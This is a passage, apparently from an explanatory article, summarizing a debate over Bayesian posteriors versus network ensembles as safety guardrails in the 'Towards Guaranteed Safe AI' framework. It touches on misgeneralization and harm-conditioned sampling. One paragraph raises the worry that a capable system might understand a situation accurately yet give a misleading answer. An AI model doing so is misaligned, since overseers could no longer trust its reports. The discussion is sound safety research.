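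Participants disputed this choice at length in an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 framework by Dalrymple, Bengio and others for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A defender of the Bayesian approach argued that ordinary networks often settle on one of several patterns that fit the training data. A network trained to distinguish types of tank may instead learn to tell night from day, and an agent trained to collect coins may learn to move right. Both fail in unfamiliar situations, and keeping track of every plausible pattern should make such failures less likely or at least easier to detect.

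A critic asked why five samples from a posterior should help if an ensemble of five networks does not. If a million samples are necessary, a system that is cautious about all of them might never act. The critic also expected a posterior over ordinary networks to include many with the same false patterns, so its uncertainty would resemble that of an ensemble. If another prior would work better, developers could adjust ordinary training to favour the same theories.

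The defender agreed that, with a prior over ordinary networks, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a large ensemble. A Bayesian method might still need far less computation than a large enough ensemble, come with mathematical guarantees, make it easier to condition on very unlikely events, or use a prior that people can understand and change. The defender acknowledged that these benefits were speculative without a concrete algorithm. The critic thought that only the last benefit was important and that an ensemble of interpretable predictors would provide most of it.

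The running example supports the critic's point about small samples. Five ordinary draws from the posterior include C only about 5% of the time. But if the sampler can draw theories conditional on harm, five draws include C more than 99.9% of the time. The ability to condition on unlikely events therefore seems more valuable than the critic allows. Developers could imitate this with an ensemble by training some of its networks to fit the data while predicting harm. But they would then have to decide how plausible each of those networks was, which again requires the prior and the likelihood.

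The defender responded to the concern about too much caution by arguing that theories can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. Similarly, nobody can guess the floor plan of a randomly chosen building, but almost every plausible plan has a door. This argument is good when harm probabilities are averaged across theories, but weaker for a guardrail that uses the highest one, because a single theory that predicts a high probability of harm would be enough to block the action.

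Benchmark results for TabPFN-3.5, an approximate Bayesian method, give some indirect evidence. The method leads on familiar kinds of tables but trails tuned ensembles of ordinary networks on some unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what defenders of the Bayesian approach would hope. But the comparison changes the prior, the training data and the type of network at once, so it cannot show whether the posterior itself causes the weaker results. Prior Labs could respond by adjusting its prior, which fits the defenders' point that people can change priors.

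The critic's deeper objection was that neither method ensures that a network's answers reflect what it has learned. A capable system might model an unfamiliar situation accurately and still give a misleading answer, and the critic saw no reason why a posterior would be more certain to include honest predictors than an ensemble. The defender replied that the world model is not supposed to be an agent, but agreed that guaranteeing this would require another property, such as interpretability.

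Bengio also defends the computation this approach requires by arguing that, with more of it, a trained estimator can converge to the true posterior without needing unlimited data, so safety could improve as computers become more powerful. Adding more networks to an ordinary ensemble only gives a better estimate of what its training method tends to produce, which need not be the posterior. How much this advantage improves safety depends on how well the posterior itself reflects the dangers.
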